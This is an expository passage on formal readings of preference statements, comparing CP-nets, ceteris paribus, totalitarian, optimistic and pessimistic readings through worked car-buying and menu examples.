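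The tables stay small if each attribute has few parents. With ten two-valued attributes and at most two parents each, she fills in no more than 40 lines, although there are 1,024 options. Boutilier and colleagues point out that people already gave shopping sites simpler information of this kind. One service, Active Buyer's Guide, asked users for unconditional ceteris paribus statements and rough information about how much each preference mattered.

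Finding the best car takes one pass through the graph, from parents to children. The dealer sets type to SUV and price to low, then looks up transmission for an SUV and sets it to manual. The cheap manual SUV is the best of the eight because correcting any other car's attributes in the same order leads to it, and each correction moves to the better car in a matched pair. The work grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

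The same method works when some values are fixed. If the customer's family insists on a minivan, the dealer keeps that value and fills in the rest, which gives the cheap automatic minivan. Boutilier and colleagues describe a system that uses this method to display medical records. A physician states in advance how she would like the scans, graphs and notes to appear, including which items she would rather hide when others are visible. Whenever a reader opens or closes an item, the program keeps that choice and recomputes the best layout for everything else.

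The shortcut doesn't cover every restriction. If the lot has only expensive SUVs and cheap minivans, no attribute has a fixed value, and the dealer has to compare cars. The two leading candidates are the expensive manual SUV and the cheap automatic minivan, and the net doesn't determine which is preferred.

Comparing two cars can be much harder than finding the best one, because the dealer has to search for a chain between them. Take an automatic SUV and a manual minivan at the same price. If he starts from the minivan and changes its type first, he gets a manual SUV, which ranks above the automatic SUV, so that route fails. He has to change the transmission first and the type second. With three attributes he can try every route, but the number of options to pass through doubles with each additional two-valued attribute.

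The difficulty depends on the shape of the graph. Brafman and Domshlak report that it ranges from polynomial time, which is manageable, to PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method is fast in every case.

A shop often only needs to display its cars in an order that doesn't contradict the customer's stated preferences, so it doesn't have to find out whether she has ranked any two adjacent cars. It can sort by type, then by price, then by the transmission she prefers for that type. Boutilier and colleagues use this construction to prove that a CP-net without cycles is always consistent. The resulting list is lexicographic and puts every SUV above every minivan, which is compatible with what she said but goes beyond it.

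### A priority nobody stated

The four remarks in the CP-net tell the dealer more than the three unconditional remarks did. They decide 22 of the 28 pairs instead of 19, and leave 14 rankings instead of 48. Yet both sets start from 12 matched pairs. The difference comes from longer chains. At either price, the net produces a complete order:

manual SUV ≻ automatic SUV ≻ automatic minivan ≻ manual minivan.

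Every SUV now ranks above every minivan at the same price. The automatic SUV ranks above the automatic minivan, even though automatic is the wrong transmission for an SUV and the right one for a minivan. This ranking makes type more important than transmission, although the customer never said it was.

In general, violating a preference about a parent feature is worse than violating one about its child. Boutilier and colleagues noticed this effect and called it somewhat surprising. In their example, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and wants white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable. Fish soup with the wrong wine ranks above vegetable soup with the right one.

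Dubois, Prade and Touazi (2013), in *Conditional Preference Nets and Possibilistic Logic*, treat this as a defect. They object that CP-nets "implicitly privilege" parents, and that this priority holds in only some comparisons. In one of their examples, an attribute has two children, which have children of their own. Going against both grandchildren is better than going against both children, which is better than going against the parent. But the net doesn't rank an option that goes against one child and one grandchild relative to an option that goes against both children, or even to one that goes against the parent. They find this "troublesome", since anyone who accepts the first ordering would expect one here too.

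They favor possibilistic logic, in which each preference carries a priority level and the user can leave the order of two levels open. Priorities then appear only where somebody has put them. This is a different way of stating preferences rather than a repair of CP-nets. They also show that earlier translations of CP-nets into this logic do not, in general, reproduce the same order.

The problem is sharpest for a customer who doesn't care about type. Suppose she replaces her first remark with "I don't mind whether it's an SUV or a minivan", but still wants a manual in an SUV and an automatic in a minivan. At a given price, she prefers the manual SUV to the automatic SUV, which is as good as the automatic minivan. She also prefers the automatic minivan to the manual minivan, which is as good as the manual SUV. This makes the manual SUV better than itself, so her remarks are contradictory when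 read as a CP-net, even though they sound sensible.

Boutilier and colleagues come closest to replying when they discuss a case with this structure. Such a speaker wants two attributes to match and doesn't mean to put one below the other, so making one the parent misrepresents her. They suggest two alternatives. The dealer can draw arrows both ways, so that her preference about type also depends on transmission. The manual SUV and the automatic minivan then both beat the two mismatched cars, and neither beats the other. Or he can merge type and transmission into one attribute with four values and ask her to rank those directly.

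A net with arrows in both directions may be contradictory, so the dealer has to check it, and merging attributes makes the tables larger. Boutilier and colleagues prefer to avoid cycles where they can. They found it hard to think of natural cyclic examples in many domains, because a cycle implies that its attributes are equally important, which they usually aren't.

The priority can also be defended more directly. "Automatic SUV over automatic minivan" is one of the four matched pairs in the customer's first remark. If she would take the minivan there, the remark was false on the ceteris paribus reading, and the priority in the CP-net merely follows from what she said. This defense is logically correct, but it holds her to a demanding interpretation of her words. When she said she preferred an SUV, she may well have pictured each car with the transmission that suits it. Both cars in the matched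 pair have an automatic, which she would consider a drawback in the SUV and an advantage in the minivan.

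## What "all else equal" means when features are linked

On the ceteris paribus reading, the dealer compares cars that are equal in everything but type, so he needs to know what "everything" includes. For the eight cars, it means price and transmission, because those are the other two attributes on the list. But whoever wrote the list chose how to describe the cars, and a different description can reverse the comparison.

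Suppose SUVs cost $40,000 on average and minivans $32,000. The customer values an SUV at $5,000 more than a minivan, and apart from that she only cares how much she pays. The dealer can hold price equal in two ways:

- He can compare cars with the same sticker price, say $36,000 each. She gets $5,000 more value for the same money, so the SUV wins by $5,000.
- He can compare cars with the same price relative to the average for their type, say exactly average. The SUV now costs $8,000 more and is worth only $5,000 more to her, so it loses by $3,000.

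She ranks all the cars the same way in both comparisons. Type is preferentially independent of price under both descriptions, but "I prefer an SUV" is true of her under the first and "I prefer a minivan" is true under the second. The two descriptions contain the same information, since anyone who knows a car's type and one of the two prices can work out the other by adding or subtracting the average.

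If the dealer measures relative price as a percentage, even the independence disappears. At half the average price, the SUV costs $20,000 and the minivan $16,000, so the SUV wins by $1,000, but at the full average it loses by $3,000. She would then need a conditional statement to describe a preference she can state unconditionally using sticker prices.

The eight cars have the same problem, because a "low" price could mean less than $36,000 or less than usual for that type of car. An SUV at $38,000 is expensive in the first sense and cheap in the second, so the dealer can't list the four matched pairs until he decides what "low" means. Sticker price is the natural choice for a buyer with a fixed budget. But a buyer who pictures a mid-range model of each type is holding relative price equal, perhaps without noticing.

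The dealer can't avoid the choice by holding both prices equal, because an SUV and a minivan with the same sticker price always differ by $8,000 in relative price. No pair would qualify, so "all else equal" has to mean holding only some of the other features equal.

Speakers rarely list the features they are holding equal. In *Pairwise Combinative Preferences*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2001) recalls telling his wife that a round table would be better than a square one for their living room. He was comparing any round table with any square table that didn't differ significantly from it in "height, sort of wood, finishing, price, etc." His wife had to work out what the "etc." covered.

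### Seats, fuel and price tags

Some features can't stay equal because they are part of what the speaker named. Suppose the dealer defines a minivan as a car with a low floor and three rows of seats. An SUV with that layout would be a minivan, so he has nothing to compare if he holds the layout equal. Because of this logical link, he has to let the layout change with the type, and the customer's preference for SUVs then includes her opinion of the layout. If he wants to know her opinion of the layout separately, he has to replace "type" with more basic attributes, such as layout, ride height and appearance.

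Whether the link is logical depends on his definitions. Another dealer might call any family car with sliding doors a minivan, including one with two rows of seats. He can hold the seating layout equal like any other attribute.

Causal links are harder, because the dealer can choose whether to hold the linked feature equal. SUVs tend to be heavier than minivans, and heavier cars burn more fuel. Suppose the extra fuel costs $6,000 over the years the customer keeps the car, and she values the SUV at $5,000 more before counting fuel. The SUV comes out $5,000 ahead if the dealer holds fuel cost equal, but $1,000 behind if he lets it rise with weight. He could hold fuel cost equal by comparing a hybrid SUV with an ordinary minivan, but few customers have that pair in mind.

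The right choice depends on what he will do with her remark. If he also plans to ask about running costs and combine her answers, he should hold fuel cost equal, or he will count it twice. But if she has already thought about owning each car, fuel included, and still prefers the SUV, she must value it at over $6,000 more than the minivan. A dealer who subtracts the fuel cost again may talk her into the wrong car.

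The link between type of car and price is statistical. SUVs cost more than minivans on average, but some are cheap, and a customer who is free to choose can pick one of those. The dealer should therefore usually hold price equal. This can produce odd pairs, such as a basic SUV and a very well-equipped minivan at $36,000. If equipment also matters to the customer, the dealer may find hardly any cars that match on both equipment and price.

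Sometimes it is better for a comparison to keep the statistical link between features. Doyle and Wellman mention a knitwear manufacturer who knows that Danes are taller than Sicilians and ships more large sizes to Denmark. He needs to know the heights of the Danes who will buy his sweaters. If he compared only Danes and Sicilians with the same diet and family background, he might ship the wrong sizes. Similarly, a traveler who has to take whichever SUV the rental company has left can't select an unusually cheap one, so her comparison should include the usual price difference.

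### When no two cars match

Suppose the dealer takes "I prefer an SUV to a minivan" to compare only cars with the same sticker price, but his SUVs cost at least $36,000 and his minivans at most $34,000. No SUV on the lot has the same price as a minivan, so the statement doesn't directly rank any two cars he has for sale.

The ceteris paribus reading requires the customer to prefer the SUV in every matched pair. When there are no matched pairs, nothing can violate that requirement, so the statement is what logicians call vacuously true. "I prefer a minivan to an SUV" is vacuously true for the same reason, so the dealer could record both statements without contradiction. In Doyle and Wellman's theory, which starts from "at least as good as", the two types come out "equally great". A dealer who took this for indifference would be wrong about a customer who values the SUV at $5,000 more.

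The remark can still help indirectly. Suppose a $33,000 SUV arrives and the customer has also said that she prefers to pay less. The dealer has no minivan at $33,000, but he can imagine one. She would prefer the new SUV to the imaginary minivan because the prices match, and the imaginary minivan to the real one at $34,000 because it costs less, so she would prefer the new SUV to the real minivan too. He can't do this for his other SUVs, because every minivan has the advantage of costing less than any of them.

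Doyle and Wellman advise including fictitious options, but they also say that an agent shouldn't have to compare individuals that its knowledge or its own makeup rules out. The two recommendations are consistent if we distinguish cars that nobody stocks from cars that nobody could build. A $33,000 minivan is easy to imagine even if nobody stocks one, but an SUV with a minivan's layout is impossible under the first dealer's definition, so asking the customer to rank it would be pointless.

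Restricting the options also has a drawback. Doyle and Wellman prove that if a general preference fails, some restricted set of options makes the opposite preference true. Suppose a customer would choose the SUV in three of the four matched pairs and the minivan in the fourth. On a lot that stocks only the fourth pair, she counts as preferring minivans, so her choices there reflect the dealer's stock as much as her own tastes.

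### Hansson's smaller alternatives

Logicians have often taken the options to be possible worlds, which specify every fact. "Everything else" then includes the customer's fuel bills, the weather in Lisbon and next week's lottery numbers. Some of these can't stay the same when she changes cars, and others allow strange circumstances in which her preference might not hold. Hansson (1996), in *What is ceteris paribus preference?*, replaces worlds with smaller descriptions that he calls *contextually complete alternatives*.

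A set of alternatives is contextually complete if it has at least two members, no member contradicts itself, and each member settles every point that any other member settles. If the dealer describes one car as automatic, he must say whether each of the others is automatic, but he doesn't have to mention the lottery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives a practical reason for working this way. People can't deliberate about anything as large as a whole world, so they consider some aspects of a choice and leave out many others they could have considered.

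Hansson then gets from the ranking of complete alternatives to a general statement in three steps.

1. He rewrites the statement. Normally "p is better than q" compares p without q to q without p, as in von Wright's expansion rule. But if the context rules out p without q, he uses p alone. For example, a customer says she would rather have an SUV than a car with three rows of seats, and every SUV on the lot has three rows. The old rule looks for SUVs without three rows and finds none. Hansson's version compares the SUVs with the three-row cars that aren't SUVs, which is probably what she meant.
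2. He selects pairs of complete alternatives. Each pair has one member that fits the first side of the rewritten statement and one that fits the second. A *representation function* picks out the pairs that are relevant.
3. He checks the ranking. The statement "p is at least as good as q" holds if the first member ranks at least as high as the second in every selected pair.

The representation function determines how a preference statement is read. The SUV remark has 16 candidate pairs among the eight cars. A function that selects all 16 gives the totalitarian reading, and one that selects the 4 matched pairs gives the ceteris paribus reading. In both cases, the result is the "at least as good as" version of the reading.

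This format handles linked features better than a rule that requires exact equality. The function can select pairs in which fuel cost differs, if fuel cost is supposed to follow from the type. Hansson also suggests that a similarity relation could guide the selection. If the dealer's lot has no matched pair, he could use such a relation to compare each SUV with the most similar minivan.

But similarity brings back the problem of the two prices. By sticker price, the minivan closest to the $36,000 SUV costs $34,000. The SUV is the better deal by $3,000, because the customer pays $2,000 more for $5,000 of extra value. By relative price, the closest minivan costs $28,000, since both cars are then $4,000 below average. The SUV is now the worse deal by $3,000, because the customer pays $8,000 more for the same extra value.

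The format also relies on someone to choose good alternatives. "Complete" only means that the descriptions are equally detailed. A dealer who left price out of every description would still satisfy Hansson's definition, but could not tell that the customer's answer depends on price.

### Writing the list into the formula

A more direct remedy is to make the speaker or the listener write the list down. van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2009), in *Everything Else Being Equal*, build a logic in which the list is part of the formula. They take over Doyle and Wellman's grouping of options, but they define the groups by a set of sentences, Γ (the Greek letter gamma). Two options belong to the same group if they agree on the truth of every sentence in Γ. In this notation, the SUV remark becomes:

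[∅](SUV → [Γ]≤ ¬minivan)

The symbol [∅] means "for every option", and [Γ]≤ means "for every option that agrees with this one on Γ and ranks at least as high". The arrow means "if ... then", and ¬ means "not". The whole formula means "For every SUV, no car that agrees with it on the list and ranks at least as high is a minivan." The three logicians assume here that the customer can rank every pair of options, so each SUV ranks above every minivan that agrees with it on the list.

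The two meanings of the price example now have different formulas. Γ contains sentences such as "it costs $36,000" in one and "it costs $4,000 less than the average for its type" in the other. An empty Γ gives the totalitarian reading. Two people who disagree about what the customer meant can therefore identify the sentence that one of them would add to Γ or remove from it.

The logic doesn't determine which sentences belong in Γ. Van Benthem and his coauthors offer a default, close to von Wright's original principle, that puts every basic sentence the comparison doesn't mention into Γ. The result therefore depends on the vocabulary. If the dealer's vocabulary has sentences for both sticker price and relative price, the default includes both, and no SUV matches any minivan.

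They also claim that a customer can't prefer each of two things to the other if at least one option of each kind exists. That condition is too weak once the list includes any feature. The lot with SUVs from $36,000 and minivans up to $34,000 has both kinds, but no SUV there has the same price as a minivan. So with sticker price on the list, "SUV over minivan" and "minivan over SUV" are both true. The claim requires at least one pair of options, one of each kind, that match on the listed features.

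A list that changes from one remark to the next can also break transitivity, as van Benthem and colleagues show. The same thing can happen under von Wright's expansion rule if some combination of features is missing. Suppose a customer prefers a sunroof to heated seats, and heated seats to a tow bar. We would like to conclude that she prefers a sunroof to a tow bar, including when both cars have heated seats. The chain would go like this:

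sunroof and heated seats ≻ sunroof and tow bar ≻ heated seats and tow bar.

The first step holds the sunroof equal, and the second holds the tow bar equal. But if no manufacturer combines a sunroof with a tow bar, the car in the middle doesn't exist. She can then rank the last car above the first without contradicting either remark.

The list is easiest to write when the problem already separates what a person controls from what she doesn't. Van Benthem and his coauthors use the example of a *Nash equilibrium* in game theory, where no player can do better by changing only her own strategy. Each player holds the other players' strategies equal and lets her own payoff vary, since that is what she is trying to improve. The customer choosing a car for herself can likewise let fuel costs vary, since they result from her choice. The list may also be infinite. Van Benthem and his coauthors give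 a complete set of inference rules for finite lists, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has yet found one for arbitrary infinite lists.

### Equal or normal

People also use "ceteris paribus" to mean "all else being normal". Van Benthem and his coauthors illustrate this with someone who prefers red wine to white unless he is eating fish. Eating fish is an exception that defeats the rule, and the rule doesn't cover which wine he prefers then.

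A preference stated "all else being equal" holds even when the background is unusual. In one example, someone prefers a raincoat to an umbrella when the boots are held equal. She then prefers the raincoat whether or not she has her boots. She may still choose an umbrella with boots over a raincoat without them, since the boots aren't equal in that comparison.

The wine drinker's preference fails this test. If we hold the meal fixed, he prefers red with meat but white with fish, so he would have to add a condition such as "with meat". Under the normality version, he can leave his remark as it is, but the listener has to know that fish counts as abnormal.

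The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more extreme case, in which the red wine is poisoned and the white isn't. Neither version makes him choose the poison. The equality version excludes the pair because only one wine is poisoned, assuming poison is on the list, and the normality version excludes it because poisoned wine isn't normal. If both wines are poisoned, the equality version still ranks the red higher, but the normality version doesn't rank them.

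Reading "all else equal" as "all else normal" can commit a speaker to a lot. When the normal conditions form a finite list, van Benthem and his coauthors express the wine remark by ranking every fishless meal with red wine at least as high as every fishless meal with white, however else the meals differ. Suppose a dealer did the same for cars and counted a car as normal if it ran properly. Every working SUV would then have to rank at least as high as every working minivan, regardless of price, so the totalitarian reading would still apply to all working cars.

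Doyle and Wellman compare their theory with a proposal by Boutilier based on the most likely or normal situations. They think his approach better captures the way people state a preference as a default, while theirs can express preferences that hold in every context. The choice between them depends on how the speaker would respond to an exception. She was speaking about normal cases if she would say "well, obviously not with fish", but she meant the preference to hold in every context if she would take the remark back.

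### Coffee and tea

Economists often describe options as bundles of goods, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on preferences points out that this is ambiguous. Preferring coffee to tea means preferring to do something with it, which for a consumer may be drinking it and for a merchant stocking it. One person can have opposite preferences in the two roles. A café owner, for example, may prefer to drink tea but to stock coffee, because coffee earns more.

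When she talks about drinking, we would hold the cup size, time of day and price equal. Caffeine is a harder case because if she drinks coffee to wake up, comparing it with a tea that has the same amount of caffeine removes her reason for choosing it. When she talks about stocking, we would hold the shelf space and her spending on supplies equal, but profit has to vary because it is why she stocks either one.

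In the simplest version of Doyle and Wellman's theory, the grouping depends only on the two propositions she compares. If she says "coffee" and "tea" both times, the grouping is the same. To get different groupings, we have to rewrite her remarks as "I drink coffee" and "I stock coffee", or add her purpose to the context ourselves, which the theory allows.

In Hansson's approach, we account for the difference earlier, when we choose the alternatives. These might be breakfasts for the drinker and supply orders for the merchant. Shelf space then appears only in the descriptions of orders, so we don't have to decide whether to hold it equal when comparing breakfasts. But we can't tell from the sentence "I prefer coffee to tea" which set of alternatives to use.

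The explicit list used by van Benthem and his coauthors is most useful after that choice is made. Two people who agree that the owner is talking about supply orders can still disagree about whether to hold the number of customers equal, and they have to settle that to write the formula. But the list can't change the alternatives from breakfasts to supply orders. If none of the alternatives includes information about stock, adding "the shelf space is the same" to Γ has no effect on the comparison.

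Economists have tried to deal with the ambiguity by using a *household production function*, which describes how people turn goods into the results they want. According to the encyclopedia, these functions are very difficult to determine, so it is often simpler to describe the results directly. The café owner's supplier doesn't need such a function to understand her. When she tells him she prefers coffee, she is placing an order, so he sends her coffee to sell, even if she is drinking tea while they talk.

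## Other readings: typical, best, worst and average cases, and partial restrictions

When a customer says she prefers an SUV to a minivan, she may be picturing one car of each type, not every SUV and minivan. Brafman and Domshlak mention this possibility alongside the two main readings. On the *typical* reading, she prefers a typical SUV to a typical minivan. The dealer then has to work out which cars are typical, a problem Brafman and Domshlak call a "thorny issue".

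Suppose the dealer picks the expensive automatic SUV and the cheap automatic minivan as typical, because SUVs usually cost more. On the typical reading, her remark means only that she prefers this SUV to this minivan, which is true in 20,160 of the 40,320 rankings. The ceteris paribus reading leaves that pair undecided because the prices differ, so her remark can be true on one reading and false on the other. Of the 2,520 rankings that fit the ceteris paribus reading, 420 put this minivan above this SUV. A customer with one of those rankings prefers an SUV to an otherwise identical minivan, but she prefers the typical minivan to the typical SUV. If the dealer had picked two typical cars with the same price and transmission, the ceteris paribus reading would imply the typical reading.

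### The best SUV and the worst minivan

Other readings use the best or worst car of each type. We get them by changing "every" to "some" in the totalitarian rule, as Kaci does in her definitions:

- totalitarian: every SUV beats every minivan
- *optimistic*: some SUV beats every minivan
- *pessimistic*: some minivan loses to every SUV
- *opportunistic*: some SUV beats some minivan

If the customer can rank all eight cars without ties, each new rule, like the totalitarian one, needs just one comparison. The optimistic reading compares her favorite SUV with her favorite minivan, and the pessimistic reading compares her least favorite of each. The opportunistic reading requires only that her favorite SUV rank above her least favorite minivan.

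The optimistic reading is true whenever the top car is an SUV, which happens in half of all rankings, or 20,160. The pessimistic reading is true whenever the bottom car is a minivan, which also happens in 20,160 rankings. The opportunistic reading fails only if all four minivans rank above all four SUVs. That happens in 576 rankings, so the reading is true in the other 39,744.

None of the three readings determines which of two particular cars the buyer prefers. Even if the dealer knows that her favorite car is an SUV, he can't tell which SUV it is, and she may rank any of the others below any minivan. But he does know to take her to the SUVs, provided she can choose freely among them. Such a buyer has a good reason to compare the best car of each type. A traveler who has to take whatever the rental company has left may care more about avoiding the worst car, so the pessimistic reading suits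 her better.

### A car drawn at random

On the *average* reading, the average value of an SUV to the traveler is higher than that of a minivan. This reading requires a value function, since a ranking from better to worse has no numbers to average.

Her ranking alone is sometimes enough to determine which type is worth more on average. Suppose the cars within each type are equally likely. If her best SUV beats her best minivan, her second-best SUV beats her second-best minivan, and so on down to the fourth, then the average SUV is worth more, whatever numbers she assigns. This happens in 8,064 rankings. In another 8,064, the minivans win all four comparisons, so the average minivan is worth more. In the remaining 24,192, the answer depends on how much better she finds one car than the next.

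In every ranking that fits the ceteris paribus reading, the SUV also wins on average, but this assumes that all eight cars are equally likely to be drawn. Suppose the customer values an SUV at $5,000 more than a minivan and a low price at $12,000 more than a high one. Three quarters of the SUVs on the lot are expensive, and three quarters of the minivans are cheap. The average SUV is then worth $5,000 + $3,000 = $8,000 more than an expensive minivan, while the average minivan is worth $9,000 more. So the average SUV is worth $1,000 less than the average minivan, even though an SUV is worth $5,000 more than a minivan at the same price. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

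That average matters to the traveler at the rental desk, but not to a customer who can pick her own car.

### Holding only some features equal

Brafman and Domshlak asked in their slides whether any reading lay between ignoring all the unmentioned attributes and holding all of them equal. The computer scientist Nic Wilson had already given one in 2004, in *Extending CP-Nets with Stronger Conditional Preference Statements*. In his language, a statement can name the attributes that may vary freely, and the listener holds the rest equal.

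To write this down, we split the unmentioned attributes into a part e that must be equal and a part f that is free. The statement then means

(x, e, f) ≻ (x′, e, f′) for every e, every f and every f′.

The ceteris paribus and totalitarian readings are the extremes, with nothing free and everything free.

*CRISNER* puts the free attributes in square brackets, so "SUV ≻ minivan [transmission]" means that the customer prefers the SUV when the prices are equal, whatever the transmissions. The statement decides 8 pairs, because each cheap SUV beats both cheap minivans and each expensive SUV beats both expensive minivans. Only 4 of the 24 possible orders of the cheap cars fit the statement, and the same is true of the expensive cars, so 40,320 / 36 = 1,120 rankings remain. Freeing another two-valued attribute doubles the number of decided pairs.

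She can free different attributes in different remarks. Suppose she says that she prefers an SUV whatever the price, and separately that she prefers a low price, other things being equal. Among cars with the same transmission, the dealer now has a complete order:

cheap SUV ≻ expensive SUV ≻ cheap minivan ≻ expensive minivan.

Her two remarks leave 70 possible rankings. If she had freed nothing, they would have left 280, and the dealer couldn't have ranked the expensive SUV against the cheap minivan. As it is, he can make that comparison from what she told him, without guessing which remark takes priority.

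Freeing attributes can also bring back contradictions, for instance if she prefers an SUV whatever the price and a low price whatever the type. Wilson gives simple conditions that guarantee consistency, and shows that when they hold, a program can find the best options efficiently.

The same language can also express the lexicographic order that puts type first, then price, then transmission. The customer lets price and transmission vary in her remark about type, only transmission in her remark about price, and nothing else in her remark about transmission. *Computational techniques for a simple theory of conditional preferences* (Wilson, 2011) confirms that the language can express preferences of this kind. The customer has to say more, but the dealer no longer has to choose the priorities himself.

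### Which reading claims the most

For the eight cars, the readings compare as follows. The typical reading here uses one typical car of each type.

| Reading of "I prefer an SUV to a minivan" | Pairs decided | Rankings left |
|---|---|---|
| Totalitarian | 16 | 576 |
| Price equal, transmission free | 8 | 1,120 |
| Ceteris paribus | 4 | 2,520 |
| Typical | 1 | 20,160 |
| Optimistic | 0 | 20,160 |
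| Pessimistic | 0 | 20,160 |
| Opportunistic | 0 | 39,744 |

One reading can allow fewer rankings than another without implying it, as the typical reading shows. But for most of the other readings, we can prove that one implies another. We assume that every combination of features exists and that the customer can rank all the cars without ties.

1. *Totalitarian implies ceteris paribus.* If every SUV beats every minivan, then each SUV beats the minivan that matches it.
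2. *Ceteris paribus implies optimistic.* Take her favorite minivan. The SUV with the same price and transmission beats it, and so by transitivity beats every other minivan too.
3. *Ceteris paribus implies pessimistic.* Take her least favorite SUV. It beats the minivan with the same price and transmission, so that minivan also loses to every other SUV.

The optimistic and pessimistic readings each imply the opportunistic one, but neither implies the other. Her favorite and least favorite cars could both be SUVs, for example. Both the optimistic and the pessimistic reading hold in 11,520 rankings, including all 2,520 that fit the ceteris paribus reading.

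The optimistic, pessimistic and opportunistic readings are weaker than the ceteris paribus reading, and so is the typical reading if the two typical cars match. Brafman and Domshlak think the ceteris paribus reading is probably the weakest natural one. They can be right only if people don't naturally mean any of these weaker readings, and logic can't settle that because it depends on what speakers mean.

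The proof also relies on each car having a match. Suppose nobody makes a cheap automatic SUV. The cheap automatic minivan then has no match, and the customer may like it best of the seven remaining cars. If she does, her preference for SUVs is false on the optimistic reading, though it can still be true on the ceteris paribus one. The pessimistic reading still holds, because every remaining SUV has a matching minivan. If the missing car is instead the expensive manual minivan, the expensive manual SUV may come last, which would make the pessimistic reading false.

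If a lot has only expensive SUVs and cheap minivans, the ceteris paribus reading is vacuously true, and even the opportunistic reading can fail. Every step of the proof except Step 1 requires the missing cheap SUVs and expensive minivans.

A weak reading is less likely to be wrong, but it supports fewer inferences. Wilson points out that a recommender system that infers too little can end up with a huge number of products, none of which it can rule out as worse than another. In another paper, Wilson describes the usual kind of inference, which adds only transitivity to what the user said, as rather conservative, and defines a method that infers more. The extra inferences are guesses about the user, who may want to take some of them back.

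### Rules with exceptions

The weaker readings decide few pairs, but their main advantage is that they let a speaker state a rule and then an exception. Da Silva Neves and Kaci give the example of a diner who prefers fish to meat but prefers poultry to red tuna.

Nobody would think she had contradicted herself. But under both main readings, a rule and its exception contradict each other, in this case because the rule ranks red tuna above poultry.

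One remedy is to let the more specific statement override the more general one. Kaci describes how Tan and Pearl did this for ceteris paribus preferences in 1994. Suppose the menu offers sole, red tuna, poultry and beef, and the diner keeps her wine and dessert the same. The waiter goes through her remarks like this:

1. He applies the exception, because red tuna is only one kind of fish and poultry only one kind of meat. Poultry ranks above red tuna.
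2. He applies the rule wherever it doesn't conflict with the exception. Sole ranks above poultry and beef, and red tuna ranks above beef.
3. He drops the one remaining comparison, red tuna over poultry.

He gets a complete order: sole, poultry, red tuna, beef. This seems to be just what she meant.

But he had to know which remark was more specific. That is easy when one description falls inside the other, as red tuna falls inside fish. It is harder if she says she wants white wine with fish and red wine with spicy food, and then orders a spicy fish curry. Neither remark is more specific, so the waiter has to ask. Kaci notes that the approach based on normal situations, which van Benthem and his coauthors use, also needs extra information, because someone has to say what is normal.

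With the optimistic reading, the waiter can avoid the contradiction without knowing which remark is the exception. The diner's rule then only requires her to prefer some fish to all the meat, and sole can be that fish even if red tuna ranks below poultry. If we consider only the main dishes, three of the 24 possible orders fit both remarks. All three put sole first and poultry above red tuna, but beef can go in any of the three places below sole, so the waiter no longer knows whether she prefers red tuna to beef.

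The optimistic reading handles exceptions well because it grew out of *default reasoning*, the study of rules that hold unless something unusual happens. "Birds fly" is a good rule even though penguins don't fly, because it is about the most normal birds. Similarly, a preference statement under the optimistic reading is about the most preferred options. Boutilier's *A Modal Characterization of Defeasible Deontic Conditionals and Conditional Goals* uses methods from default reasoning to work out an agent's actual preferences from conditional ones.

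### Ranking eight menus from three remarks

The waiter may need a full ranking, for instance because the kitchen has run out of the diner's first choice. Many rankings usually fit a set of optimistic statements. Da Silva Neves and Kaci describe an algorithm that selects one by assuming every option is as good as the statements allow.

Their example has eight menus, with fish or meat, white or red wine, and cake or ice cream. The diner makes three remarks:

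- A: she prefers fish to meat.
- B: she prefers red wine with cake to white wine with ice cream.
- C: with fish, she prefers white wine to red.

Remarks A and B contradict each other under the totalitarian reading, because A puts fish with white wine and ice cream above meat with red wine and cake, and B reverses the order. The optimistic algorithm can satisfy both. In each round, it gives the next rank to every menu that isn't on the losing side of a remark still in use. It then crosses out each remark that has a menu from its winning side in that rank, because the optimistic reading requires only one such menu.

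1. All the meat menus are on the losing side of A. Both menus with white wine and ice cream are on the losing side of B, and both menus with fish and red wine are on the losing side of C. Only fish with white wine and cake is left, so it takes first place. It is on the winning side of A and C, so the algorithm crosses out both.
2. Only B is still in use. The algorithm puts the five menus that don't lose under B in second place, including three with meat. Two of the five have red wine and cake, so it crosses out B.
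3. The two menus with white wine and ice cream share last place.

The top choice is plausible, but the rest of the ranking is less so. Fish with white wine and ice cream ties for last place with the same meal with meat instead of fish, even though the diner said she prefers fish. After the algorithm put one fish menu first, it made no further use of that preference.

The pessimistic algorithm works from the bottom up and ranks every option as low as the remarks allow. It puts fish with white wine and ice cream in first place, tied with fish, white wine and cake. The same three remarks therefore put the ice cream menu at the bottom of one ranking and the top of the other. On the ceteris paribus reading, an algorithm that places each menu as high as possible puts this one in the third of five ranks.

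The direction matters because it determines whether the answer is unique. If we read the SUV remark optimistically but ranked every car as low as possible, we would put one SUV on top and tie the other seven cars below it, with no basis for choosing which SUV. Patel summarizes results showing that optimistic statements have a unique highest ranking, provided they are consistent, and pessimistic ones a unique lowest. Opportunistic statements have neither. Totalitarian and ceteris paribus statements have both, so a program can combine them with optimistic statements in one list and still get a single answer.

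If we give the optimistic algorithm only the SUV remark, it ranks all four SUVs first and all four minivans second. The optimistic reading alone doesn't decide any of the 16 pairs of an SUV and a minivan, so their order comes entirely from the assumption that every car is as good as possible. A dealer who uses this algorithm therefore treats the customer's first remark as a totalitarian dealer would, but he will revise his ranking where the totalitarian dealer would find a contradiction. If the customer adds that she prefers a low price, he puts the two cheap SUVs first and ties the other six cars. He no longer ranks an expensive SUV above an expensive minivan, though even a cautious ceteris paribus dealer would.

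### Kaci's postulates

Kaci tests five of the readings (totalitarian, ceteris paribus, optimistic, pessimistic and opportunistic) against nine postulates, which are rules about what should follow from a preference statement. None of the five satisfies all nine.

Under the simplest postulate, *coherence*, someone who prefers p to q doesn't also prefer q to p. Only the opportunistic reading violates it. A customer who would take some SUV over some minivan may also take some minivan over some SUV, and both statements are true in 39,168 of the 40,320 rankings. Two people with opposite tastes could therefore truthfully make the same remark. This is a good reason not to use the opportunistic reading for ordinary speech, although Kaci thinks it has uses elsewhere.

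Another postulate is that if a customer prefers "an SUV or a sedan" to a minivan, we would expect her to prefer an SUV to a minivan and also a sedan to a minivan. The pessimistic reading supports both conclusions, because the worst minivan is worse than every SUV and sedan. The optimistic reading doesn't support both, because she may prefer her favorite SUV to every minivan but rank all the sedans last.

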